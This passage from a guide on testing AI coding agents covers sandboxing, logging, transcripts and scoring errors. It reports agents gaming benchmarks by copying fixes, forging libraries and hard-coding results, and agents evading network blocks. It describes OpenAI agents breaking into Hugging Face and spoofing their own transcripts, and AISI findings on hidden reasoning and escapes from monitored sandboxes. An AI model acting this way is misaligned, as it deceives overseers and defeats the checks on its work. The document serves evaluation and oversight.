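CAIS, whose harness comparison appeared earlier, found agents copying fixes in the same way when it ran SWE-Bench Pro. Its solution has four steps:

1. Move the original Git history to a hidden location inside the container.
2. Create a new history with a single entry for the starting files.
3. Block five GitHub addresses when the container starts.
4. Restore the original history only for grading.

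CAIS warns that stronger models may get around these measures. The original history is still inside the container, for example, so an agent that searches the whole disk might find it. Keeping it on another machine until grading would be safer.

A list of blocked sites also leaves the rest of the web open. In Cursor's audit, one agent found a web page with a copy of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the correct solution. Cursor's restricted setup instead blocks all network access except to approved package registries, which developers use to download software libraries. But an agent can also find an answer through a registry. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 could install the latest version of the library it was meant to repair and read the repaired code.

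*SWE-Bench Pro V2* goes further and lets the agent reach only the server that runs the model. Before this rule, 32 of 642 runs with Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites. Afterwards, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model's server, but the block stopped it. Some agents that couldn't download a software library forged one, which made the tests pass in the agent's own workspace. The testers therefore applied only the agent's code changes to a clean container and ran the tests there, where they failed.

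Installed software can also reveal that a bug has already been fixed. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy already on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and began searching for the fix. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that a model at the AI company Poolside improved its SWE-Bench Pro score by about 20% over a weekend of training because it had learned to mine the Git history. Removing the history revealed other tricks.

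An outsider can apply most of these measures to a local editor, but fewer to a hosted agent.

| Measure | Local editor | Hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supply identical files | Yes | Yes, by uploading a fresh copy |
| Replace the Git history | Yes | Yes, before uploading |
| Fix the processor and memory | Yes | Only if the vendor offers a choice |
| Block websites for commands the agent runs | Yes | Only through the vendor's settings |
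| Turn off web search on the vendor's servers | Only through the product's settings | Only through the product's settings |
| Record which sites the machine contacts | Yes | Only if the vendor provides a log |
| Grade the changes in a clean container | Yes | Yes, after downloading them |

Testers can easily overlook web search. A firewall on the tester's computer can block a command that downloads a page, but not a web search that runs on the vendor's servers, so *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also switched off the web tools in Claude Code and Codex. A tester should try the same in an editor, then check that the setting works by asking the agent for a fact published that week.

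Cursor also offers Self-Hosted Machines, an option in which the harness loop stays in Cursor's cloud but the tools run on the customer's machine, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. A tester can then control the files and the network directly, though the results may not match those from Cursor's own machines.

Tests of how well an agent uses documentation or a project's history should leave both available. Blocking access is mainly for old public bugs with published answers. New, private tasks have no answers online, so the agent can use the internet as it would for a customer, but the tasks could then leak.

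### What happens to private tasks

If a private task gets into a model's training data, a later version may pass by recalling the answer. Any test of an editor's agent creates some risk of this, because the task goes to the vendor and often to another company that runs the model. Its secrecy then depends on how long these companies keep the data and what they allow themselves to do with it. METR's standard for companies hosting open-weight models is zero data retention, which means storing neither inputs nor outputs, and a tester should probably hold an editor to the same standard. Whether an editor meets it depends on the product, the account and the model.

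In Cursor, the main control is Privacy Mode, which is on by default for teams and which individuals can turn on. When it is on, neither Cursor nor the model providers train on the user's code, and most providers store nothing. When it is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and edits and use them to train its models. Since Cursor can update its Composer model several times a day, a task from the start of a long test could in principle influence the version tested at the end.

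Cursor's Privacy Mode has exceptions. If an abuse detector flags a conversation, the provider may keep it for investigation, and security tasks seem especially likely to be flagged. Cloud agents need an encrypted copy of the repository while they work. Using one's own API key doesn't help, because requests still pass through Cursor's servers and its zero-retention agreements no longer apply.

How GitHub Copilot handles test data depends mostly on the type of account. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used prompts, suggestions and code snippets from Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts for training unless the user opts out, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). This doesn't apply to Business and Enterprise accounts, for which Microsoft says that GitHub doesn't retain prompts sent from the editor for chat and code completion but keeps prompts sent by other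 routes for 28 days. GitHub has since planned to keep chat data for as long as the account exists, so a tester should check the current terms. GitHub also has zero-retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but they don't cover some preview features or Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic says it retains inputs and outputs from Claude Code on its consumer plans. Some organizations can get zero retention, but usually not for the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention for these models on every platform, with automated safety review. Cursor therefore blocks Fable requests from accounts in Privacy Mode until an administrator accepts the retention terms. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention for "their own internal business applications," but it is unclear whether an independent test would count.

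Zed, another code editor, doesn't store prompts or code context by default and says this holds for every model provider. But Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to the model, whichever editor is used, so it would presumably still cover Fable requests made through Zed. A tester who insists on zero retention can't, by default, run private tasks on Fable in any of these products.

Outside testers can't verify that a vendor has deleted its copies of the test data. They can reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the grading tests and reference solution off the machine until the run is over. The vendor still sees the task and the agent's attempts, but doesn't learn which attempts were correct.

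### A practical setup

For a local editor, the tester can set up a virtual machine with the editor, language servers and project, save a snapshot, and restore it before every run. The user name and folder should be neutral, and the processor and memory should stay the same across runs. The machine should contain no personal files or real passwords. It will usually need an access key to sign in to the product, however, and the agent may be able to read that key. Using a separate key with a low spending limit reduces the risk.

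Using a new account for each study keeps out old conversations, saved preferences and safety flags from earlier work. A new account for every run would rarely be practical in a study with 1,000 runs, so the tester should turn off any memory feature and run the tasks in random order. Random order makes anything the account still accumulates less likely to favor one type of task.

All traffic from the virtual machine should pass through a proxy that allows only approved addresses and logs each connection. The proxy should run outside the virtual machine so that the agent can't edit the log or remove the block. The log would show a direct download from GitHub, but a web search run on the vendor's servers would look like any other request to the product. The tester should therefore describe such a run as having restricted local access, not as offline.

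A tester can check whether an agent uses access it wasn't given by planting a decoy credential, a fake key that opens nothing but sends an alert when someone tries it. The decoy might go in a settings file outside the project folder. An alert is good evidence that the agent found and used the key, but the absence of an alert shows only that the agent didn't try this one. The same decoy should be present in every run, because a model that notices it may suspect a test and behave differently.

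Finally, the tester should hold back some private tasks. If they split the tasks at random before the first test and never send the reserve to any vendor, they can later test a new model on both groups. A much higher pass rate on the old tasks would suggest that they had leaked. With 100 tasks in each group and a true pass rate of 60% on the reserve, the tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a leak that raises the pass rate on the old tasks to 78%. Smaller leaks would often go unnoticed. Running the reserve exposes its tasks to the vendor, so it works only once for each vendor and the tester needs to keep writing new tasks.

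## Obtaining a full transcript of what the agent did

A tester needs a record of the run because a passing score doesn't show how the agent passed. The agent may have fixed the bug, copied a published fix or edited the test, and the product may have handed part of the work to another model. When an editor's agent works on the tester's own computer, the tester can usually record the commands it runs, the files it changes and the messages it displays. It is much harder to get the model's full reasoning and the instructions that the vendor's servers add.

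### Seven kinds of record

The table lists the records an outsider might get, roughly from least to most complete.

| Record | What it contains | What it usually omits | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code change | Lines added, edited and deleted | Every step that led to them | The agent can undo a change before it finishes |
| Screen recording | What the interface displayed, and when | Collapsed steps, background commands, helper agents' work | Hard to alter if the recorder runs outside the agent's machine |
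| Exported chat | Messages, often with a list of steps | System instructions, raw reasoning, long command output | The product decides what to include, and anyone can edit the file |
| Local log files | Tool requests and results, often token counts and model names | Instructions added on the server, hidden reasoning | The agent may be able to edit them |
| Event hooks and telemetry | Selected events with their times | Events that have no hook, often the text of messages | The agent may be able to turn them off, but can't recall events already sent elsewhere |
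| Captured network traffic | Requests and responses, including file contents sent to the model | Work inside the vendor's servers, and anything the proxy can't decrypt | Hard to alter if the proxy runs outside the agent's machine |
| Vendor's server logs | The model's full input, its raw reasoning, the model that answered | Activity outside the product, and whatever the vendor deletes | The vendor can edit or select them before sharing |

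The order is only approximate. For example, captured traffic may reveal a download that the vendor's logs omit because the command that made it ran on the tester's machine.

Testers can easily miss the work of helper agents and the summaries of compressed conversations. A helper agent may have its own log file, with only its final report in the main one. When the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary, a log that keeps only the original messages no longer matches what the model could read.

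The final code change can show that an agent took part, but this depends on how the product labels its work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub for traces that coding agents leave in public projects. In October 2025 they found about 2.7 million matches for commits (saved changes) carrying Claude Code's email address, but only 305 for Codex's. They also found about 2.1 million branches (separate lines of work in a project) with names starting "codex/" and about 21,000 starting "claude/". A researcher who looked only at commits would have missed nearly all of Codex's activity. Some products also let users change how the agent identifies itself in commits. These traces matter more for studying agents in ordinary use than in controlled tests, where the tester already knows which agent ran.

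An exported chat contains the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked research agents against lists of yes-or-no questions about each step. One check was whether the agent had used a code interpreter to add up some racing drivers' points. The agent running OpenAI's o3-mini only pretended to run the code. GPT-4.1 got the right total and passed 11 of the 12 checks, but added the numbers without the tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the study's weighted measure of how well agents followed the steps, but got the wrong answer. The study covered only 20 tasks, but it shows why Gritta and colleagues want the judge to see every tool request and result. They could provide these because they used an open-source agent. With a closed editor, a tester has to find them in the logs.

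Local logs are usually the most useful record a tester can get without the vendor's help. But an agent that can run commands may be able to edit files in the user's home folder, including its own log. Copying each new line to another machine as it appears reduces this risk. A hook can also help, for example by sending each command and its timestamp to a server the agent can't reach. But the hook records only what the harness passes to it, so it may miss what a background process does later.

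Records from outside the product can reveal activity that a reader of the transcript might overlook. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak.

Unless the vendor blocks inspection, captured traffic can reveal the instructions and files that the harness sends, and sometimes which model replied, as in the Composer 2 case. Only the vendor can provide server logs, and under zero data retention nobody can check afterward what the model received. A tester who wants both secrecy and a server record has to agree with the vendor on a temporary, restricted log before the first run.

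### What five products let a user keep

Export functions differ between products, and vendors change them often. The table shows some of the main options around the end of 2025.

| Product | What a user could save | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, editor and command line | Chat as text; structured events from headless runs; hook output | Headless events left out the model's reasoning |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Chat as structured data; a debug view of requests, instructions and tool results | The chat export left out the system instructions |
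| Claude Code | A log file for each session; chat as text; hook output; telemetry | Session logs left out the system instructions, and old ones expired by default |
| Codex command line | A log file for each session; structured events from headless runs | Readable reasoning was only a summary |
| Cursor cloud agents | Messages through an API; the final code changes | The API's message history left out tool results |

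The run history from Cursor's newer SDK partly fills the gaps in the first and last rows, but when the agent is hosted, the tester still depends on Cursor for any record of what happened on the machine.

A reviewer who reads Claude Code's full session logs but only the messages from a Cursor cloud agent will probably find more misbehavior in Claude Code, even if both agents behave equally well. It is fairer to compare the two using only the kinds of evidence available for both, and to report findings from any other evidence separately.

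Documentation can be out of date, so the tester should run a short trial with the build they plan to test. They could ask the agent to read a named file, run a command that prints a random string, start a helper agent and search the web, then check which of these actions appear in each record. A second trial with a very long conversation would show what the log keeps after the conversation is compressed. Both trials can be run before the main test, on tasks the tester doesn't mind exposing.

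A tester can also estimate how much of a log is missing. Suppose they pick 60 events at random from an independent record, such as the proxy's list of connections, and find every one in the product's log. If the log were missing 5% of such events, the chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the log is missing less than 5% of that kind of event. This check can't detect events that are missing from both records.

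### One passing run

Suppose an agent fixes a login bug in an open-source project and all the tests pass. The tester wants to know whether it solved the problem honestly, copied the project's published fix, edited a test, or had help from a different model. The table shows which of the last three explanations the tester can rule out, assuming each row also includes the records above it.

| Most complete record | Copied fix | Edited test | Model switch |
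|---|---|---|---|
| Final code change | No | Yes, for the final files | No |
| Screen recording | No, since it may hide steps | Yes | No, since a switch may be silent |
| Exported chat | No | Yes | No |
| Local log files | Mostly, for copying by local commands | Yes | Only if they name the model behind every reply |
| Event hooks and telemetry | More reliably, for the same commands | Yes | Same as local logs |
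| Captured network traffic | Yes, for direct downloads | Yes | Yes, if replies name the model correctly |
| Vendor's server logs | Yes, for searches on the server too | Yes | Yes, if the logs are complete and accurate |

Edited tests are the easiest problem to rule out. The tester compares the test files, and any settings that control which tests run, with the originals. Comparing the whole folder is better than relying on Git, which leaves out files that the project's settings exclude. Grading the change in a clean container with the original tests removes most of the problem.

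Copying is harder to detect from the code change alone. If the change matches the published fix almost word for word, down to an odd variable name, the tester has good reason to suspect copying. But a short fix may have only one sensible form, and an agent can reword what it copied. The tester can use the tool requests to see whether the agent opened a page containing the fix or searched the project's later history. Cursor's audit of copied fixes depended on transcripts for this reason.

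A model switch leaves no trace in the code. A screen recording captures the switch only if the product shows a notice, and Codex showed none during its early rerouting to GPT-5.2. A local log may record the model the user selected instead of the one that answered. The tester should find out which of the two the log records, perhaps by triggering a known fallback in a practice run.

No log directly proves that an agent solved a task honestly, because the tester has to rule out the other explanations. Some logs do contain strong evidence, such as the agent reproducing the bug, trying a change that fails, finding out why and then correcting it. But the model may have remembered the published fix from training, and in that case even the vendor's complete log would contain no search or download. New private tasks guard against this better than any log.

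### What published logs revealed

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a tester can learn when every call to the model goes through the tester's own software. The team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. Using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel cut the time needed from weeks to hours.

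Each agent needed a small Python function that accepts a task and returns an answer. A logging tool called Weave attached to the software libraries the agents used to call their models. It recorded each request, its settings, the tool calls and the tokens used, and labeled them with the run and the task. The team published all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

An editor such as Cursor doesn't fit easily into this design. A short function could start Cursor's agent through its SDK, but Weave couldn't record the model calls that Cursor's servers make for the agent. The tester would get only the events that Cursor returns.

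Kapoor and colleagues analyzed part of the collection, 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for a described behavior. They looked for shortcuts, instruction violations, tool failures, environment problems, self-correction and the agent's checks of its own work.

Some agents passed tasks without doing the intended work. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the automated tests.

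Runs with the same score could also differ greatly in the harm they would do in practice. On web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. In a test of airline customer service, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong card. A buyer who sees only pass rates would not know which kind of failure to expect.

The logs also showed faults in the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had hit at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it didn't necessarily cause the failure. Some agents reached a provider's rate limit and stopped without reporting an error, so the grader would have counted a wrong answer. One agent from a benchmark's official code had actual test examples in its instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and then dropped that agent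 from the analysis.

Agents that checked their own work, for example by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Agents may have more chance to check their work on easier tasks, so this doesn't establish that checking caused the success. An editor's developers could test whether it does in a controlled experiment.

The team reviewed a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which shows how often a flag was correct but gives less evidence about what Docent missed. Publishing the logs lets others look for the missed cases, and testers later found errors in some of the leaderboard's scores.

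### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders much fuller records of a serious incident in which many of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, while attempting a cybersecurity benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and was on contract to METR.

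They studied about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Network logs alone might have made the attack look like an attempt to steal answers. The investigators matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, then examined the agents' reasoning around those points. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't actually check transcripts for this.

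The same mistaken belief led agents to try to alter their own transcripts. Some developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, with false entries of this kind. All the cases they found were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The steps agents took to set up the deception were still visible in the transcripts. The investigators found no case where an agent had rewritten earlier entries, but they couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

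Most editor tests are simpler than this case, but it shows that keeping the log outside the agent's machine isn't always enough. Some agents could send false results to the official transcript even though it was outside their containers. Testers can also notice false entries by checking the transcript against an independent record of which commands ran, or against the files those commands should have changed.

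Even these records had gaps. OpenAI first shared about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI shared another 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then substantially revised their report. To check coverage, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the actions that had produced them. They estimate that their final transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

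Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. This used about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the credits paid for other work. One analysis agent reported differences between two datasets that did not exist, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments deserved particular caution because it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expect that some errors remain.

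Counts also depended on how the behavior was defined. One automated search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier searches found about 50%, using looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the grader. Anyone who publishes a rate from transcripts should also publish the definition and several borderline examples.

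OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions for the investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their account of what happened during that week is therefore much better supported than any conclusion about how common such behavior is or what in training caused it.

### What written reasoning leaves out

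Raw reasoning helped the investigators infer motives, but a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests suggesting that newer models are harder to oversee. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that help monitors are weakening faster than expected.

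One of the tests measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with this ability might also plan a substantial code change without leaving the plan in its transcript, although the test used mathematics problems rather than coding tasks.

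Another test measured whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. Newer models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit the content, the result doesn't show how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

AISI also tested whether a monitor that sees only a model's actions can catch the model escaping from a simulated sandbox. An outsider testing an editor often has similar evidence, with a list of commands and little or no raw reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested was a pre-release one with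 its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI similarly expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

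Testers should therefore treat reasoning as one kind of evidence about motive and check it against the agent's actions. If an agent writes that it will search for the published fix and then opens it, the reasoning and the action support each other. If the reasoning never mentions the fix, the tester still has to check what the agent downloaded. A better test of motive is to rerun the task under changed conditions, for example without the apparent reward for cheating. An outsider can do this with an editor's agent even if the vendor never shares the agent's raw reasoning.

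### Shared formats and review tools

Every product writes its logs differently, so a tester comparing several of them needs a common format. Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, has a trajectory format that stores a run as a list of steps. A step can include a message, reasoning, tool requests, their results and token counts. This makes it easier to search logs from several agents with the same query. Converting a log can't restore anything the product left out and may lose more details, so the tester should keep the original file.

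OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording calls to AI models, including their token use and timing. Separate fields record the model a program requested and the model that replied, which can help a tester notice when the two differ. Products often leave message text out of telemetry by default to protect privacy, so a tester who expects a full transcript should check this setting. Full usage records would have narrowed the uncertainty in Arjmandi's cost comparison.

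Inspect Scout searches collections of transcripts using either fixed rules or a language model. It suits testers who already use Inspect, and Docent is a similar tool. Fixed rules work well for finding exact events, such as a command that contacts GitHub. A language model can look for behavior that can be worded in many ways, such as presenting broken work as finished, but it makes more mistakes.

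Reviewers should read some unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts for cheating, and people confirm 30 of them. Reviewers then read a random 100 of the 960 unflagged transcripts and find two more cases. That suggests cheating in about 19 of the unflagged runs and about 49 runs overall. The 95% interval for the missed cases is wide, from about 2 to 68, but reporting only the 30 confirmed cases would hide this uncertainty. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had found, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

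### Sharing logs without leaking them

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep full logs private. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, although the investigators' private version had more than 100. OpenAI also removed some figures about transcript length and some details of how it trained and used the main model for the same reason. When it launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding raw reasoning from users. These concerns are plausible because reasoning text may reveal training methods or help a rival train its own model. But they don't explain why a vendor would withhold basic facts about a user's own run, such as which commands the agent executed.

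Testers also have reasons to be careful with transcripts, which may contain private code, a person's name in a file path, or a working access key. A transcript nearly always contains the task and may contain the answer. Agents have found AssistantBench's answers online, and publishing transcripts of a private test could let agents find its answers too.

One solution is to publish the scores, the definitions and short excerpts, and give a second evaluator access to the full logs under an agreement. Before sharing anything, the tester should search the logs automatically for keys and personal details, then have someone read a sample, because a search can miss a password that the agent split across two lines. Once the tasks are retired, the tester can publish the complete transcripts.

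Readers also need to know what is missing from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues marked paraphrased reasoning with curly braces and stated whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions. A tester can do the same, and can publish a cryptographic hash of each original log with the results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. A reviewer can later use it to confirm that the log is the one the tester used, but not that the log was complete or accurate.

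## Scoring runs and letting others check the score

After an agent stops working, software has to determine whether the run is over, grade it, store the result and average it with the others. If one of these steps goes wrong, the result can still look like an ordinary score. In 2026, an outside researcher found several such errors on respected leaderboards, which was possible only because the maintainers had published their records. Companies that sell coding agents publish scores on their own private tests, which outsiders usually can't check.

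### From a finished run to a percentage

In the simplest case, the agent edits some files and stops. A script copies the edits into a clean container, runs hidden tests there, and records a 1 if they all pass or a 0 if any fails. The tester averages the scores for each task, then averages across tasks.

An agent designed for interactive use may not finish its task cleanly. It may stop to ask whether it can change the database, and in an unattended test nobody answers. It may make the right edits but not commit them, so a grader that checks only commits finds no changes. Or it may run out of time. If the scoring software records a zero in all these cases, the tester loses information that would help interpret the score.

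| How the run ended | What a zero hides | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked a question | It may have been right to ask | The question and any reply |
| The agent stopped without submitting | The folder may contain a working fix | "Ungraded," until someone grades the files |
| It reached a time or token limit | It may already have had a passing fix | The limit, and the score of the files at that point |
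| A safety check or the model refused | The agent may have had the skill | Whether the provider or the model refused |
| The machine or connection failed | The agent may not be at fault | The fault, and any rerun |

Time limits can affect a ranking. In 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 after allowing 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks had a 5-minute limit, and the change gave OB-1 extra time on 75 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with ample time and computing power, then chose limits that would not affect the results. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceed the output limit.

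Missing grades can lower a score in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose the grader scores a share g of the runs, a share s of those succeed, and the software stores the rest as failures. Then

reported success rate = g × s

If half the runs are graded (g = 0.5) and 60% of those succeed (s = 0.6), the reported rate is 30%, because ungraded runs count as failures. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if every ungraded run failed, to 80%, if every one succeeded. Dividing the reported rate by g gives 60%, which is correct only if graded and ungraded runs succeed equally often.

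### A leaderboard that graded half of one agent's runs

Liu's November 2026 audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this error on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project whose logs recorded the agents' shortcuts described in the previous section. Liu also co-wrote the harness comparison with Han.

The error affected TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight reservations for a simulated customer. The Princeton team had run nine models in both Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, and Generalist, the team's own general-purpose harness. On the 41 tasks that involve the reservation database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that using a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

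TAU-bench grades a run only if the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent often sent the customer a closing message and exited. The customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, and in those cases the grader never checked the database and the leaderboard recorded a failure. The grader graded 98% of the Tool-Calling agent's runs but only 51% of the Generalist agent's.

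Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agents' recorded actions and applying the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the 13-point gap. Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, but five of those gaps were 3 points or less, too small to mean much with so few runs.

Dividing the 30% score by g (0.51) would have overcorrected it to 59%, well above the 43% that Liu found by grading the runs. If the 51% also holds for the 41 tasks, about 59% of graded runs succeeded, compared with only about 27% of ungraded ones.

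Some of the new passes are weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require only looking something up, TAU-bench passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing. Most of Generalist's gain came from these tasks, though Tool-Calling benefited from the same rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%, and each of the 23 newly passing runs contained the required change. *τ-bench (airline, original)* also reports known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 tasks, which complete grading can't fix.

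### Doubled costs, misattributed actions and new graders

The leaderboard also overstated many costs. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's own library, and the cost calculation added both. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For one run of Claude Opus 4.1, the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed a cost of $149.98, but Liu calculated $74.99. Both are plausible prices for 50 tasks. The doubling depended on the harness and the provider, so it could make one agent look like worse value than another.

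The published transcripts contained actions that the agents never took. TAU-bench's grader works out what the database should look like by carrying out the correct actions with the same function the agent uses. That function adds every action to one list, which the leaderboard stored as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list contained the complete correct sequence. Anyone who trained a model on these records would have trained it partly on the grader's behavior.

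Liu also found problems when regrading old runs on τ²-bench, a related benchmark with its own leaderboard. An announced correction to the grading of its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, some to passes and some to failures. For four files of telecom runs, the software identified the wrong test type and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the runs had used, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. The software issued warnings about individual tool calls but still printed a score.

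Liu reported the three Princeton errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them. By then the team had added notices to the leaderboard describing Generalist's scores as lower bounds and some costs as too high. As of November 3, the team had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports about those benchmarks. Liu also had to correct the audit, because its first version looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record and so missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored.

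The audit required no new runs or model calls. Over a few days, Liu read the two projects' public files, including encrypted logs that the Princeton team publishes with a decryption script. Nobody could audit a vendor this way if it published only a table of scores.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more of them because many other benchmarks also have grading that depends on how the agent ends a run and keep old results up after the grader changes. Liu also cites Masters and colleagues, who examined 50 code repositories and found that none reported failed or skipped runs. In a separate study, Liu and Han found a benchmark whose scoring leaves out the turn on which the agent should ask a question, so the agent can't get credit for asking.

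Liu proposes four inexpensive checks, which testers of an editor can adapt:

- Report the share of runs that the grader scored beside every success rate. For an editor, the ungraded runs should include prompts that never reached the agent.
- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio of all logged usage to usage without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting. If the vendor's servers make the calls, the tester can compare the calculated cost with the bill.
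- Label each recorded action with who took it, whether the agent, the user or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader and the task data for every score, and publish a before-and-after table when regrading old runs.

### An outside index of whole products

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index is probably the closest thing to a regular outside test of these products. Each entry combines a harness, a model and settings. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes three components as of version 2.1.

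| Component | Tasks | Work | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changing open-source projects | 0 if it fails a blocking check, otherwise 70–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Completing tasks in a terminal | Pass or fail on automated tests |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answering questions about a codebase | Pass only if the answer meets every criterion |

Each agent attempts every task three times, for 966 scored attempts. Artificial Analysis averages the three scores for each task, then the task scores in each component, then the component scores. Since the components have equal weight, one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task.

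An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs out of time or stops because of a safety refusal. The methodology has no separate category for attempts in which the agent stops to ask a question, so these presumably fail unless the work done by then passes.

Artificial Analysis gives an attempt a score of zero if the model itself refuses and the attempt ends. If the provider's safety system blocks the attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to 10 times and scores it zero only if every rerun is also blocked. The reruns separate the agent's skill from the effects of an erratic safety check, but they can hide how often customers run into that check. If a check blocked half of all attempts at random, the chance that it would block an attempt and all 10 reruns would be less than 0.1%. The published refusal rate would be near zero, because it leaves out attempts that a rerun has replaced.

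When a product falls back to another model, Artificial Analysis scores the completed attempt as usual. The score matches what a customer gets, though it may reflect two models. The published refusal rate includes fallbacks, so readers can see roughly how often this happens.

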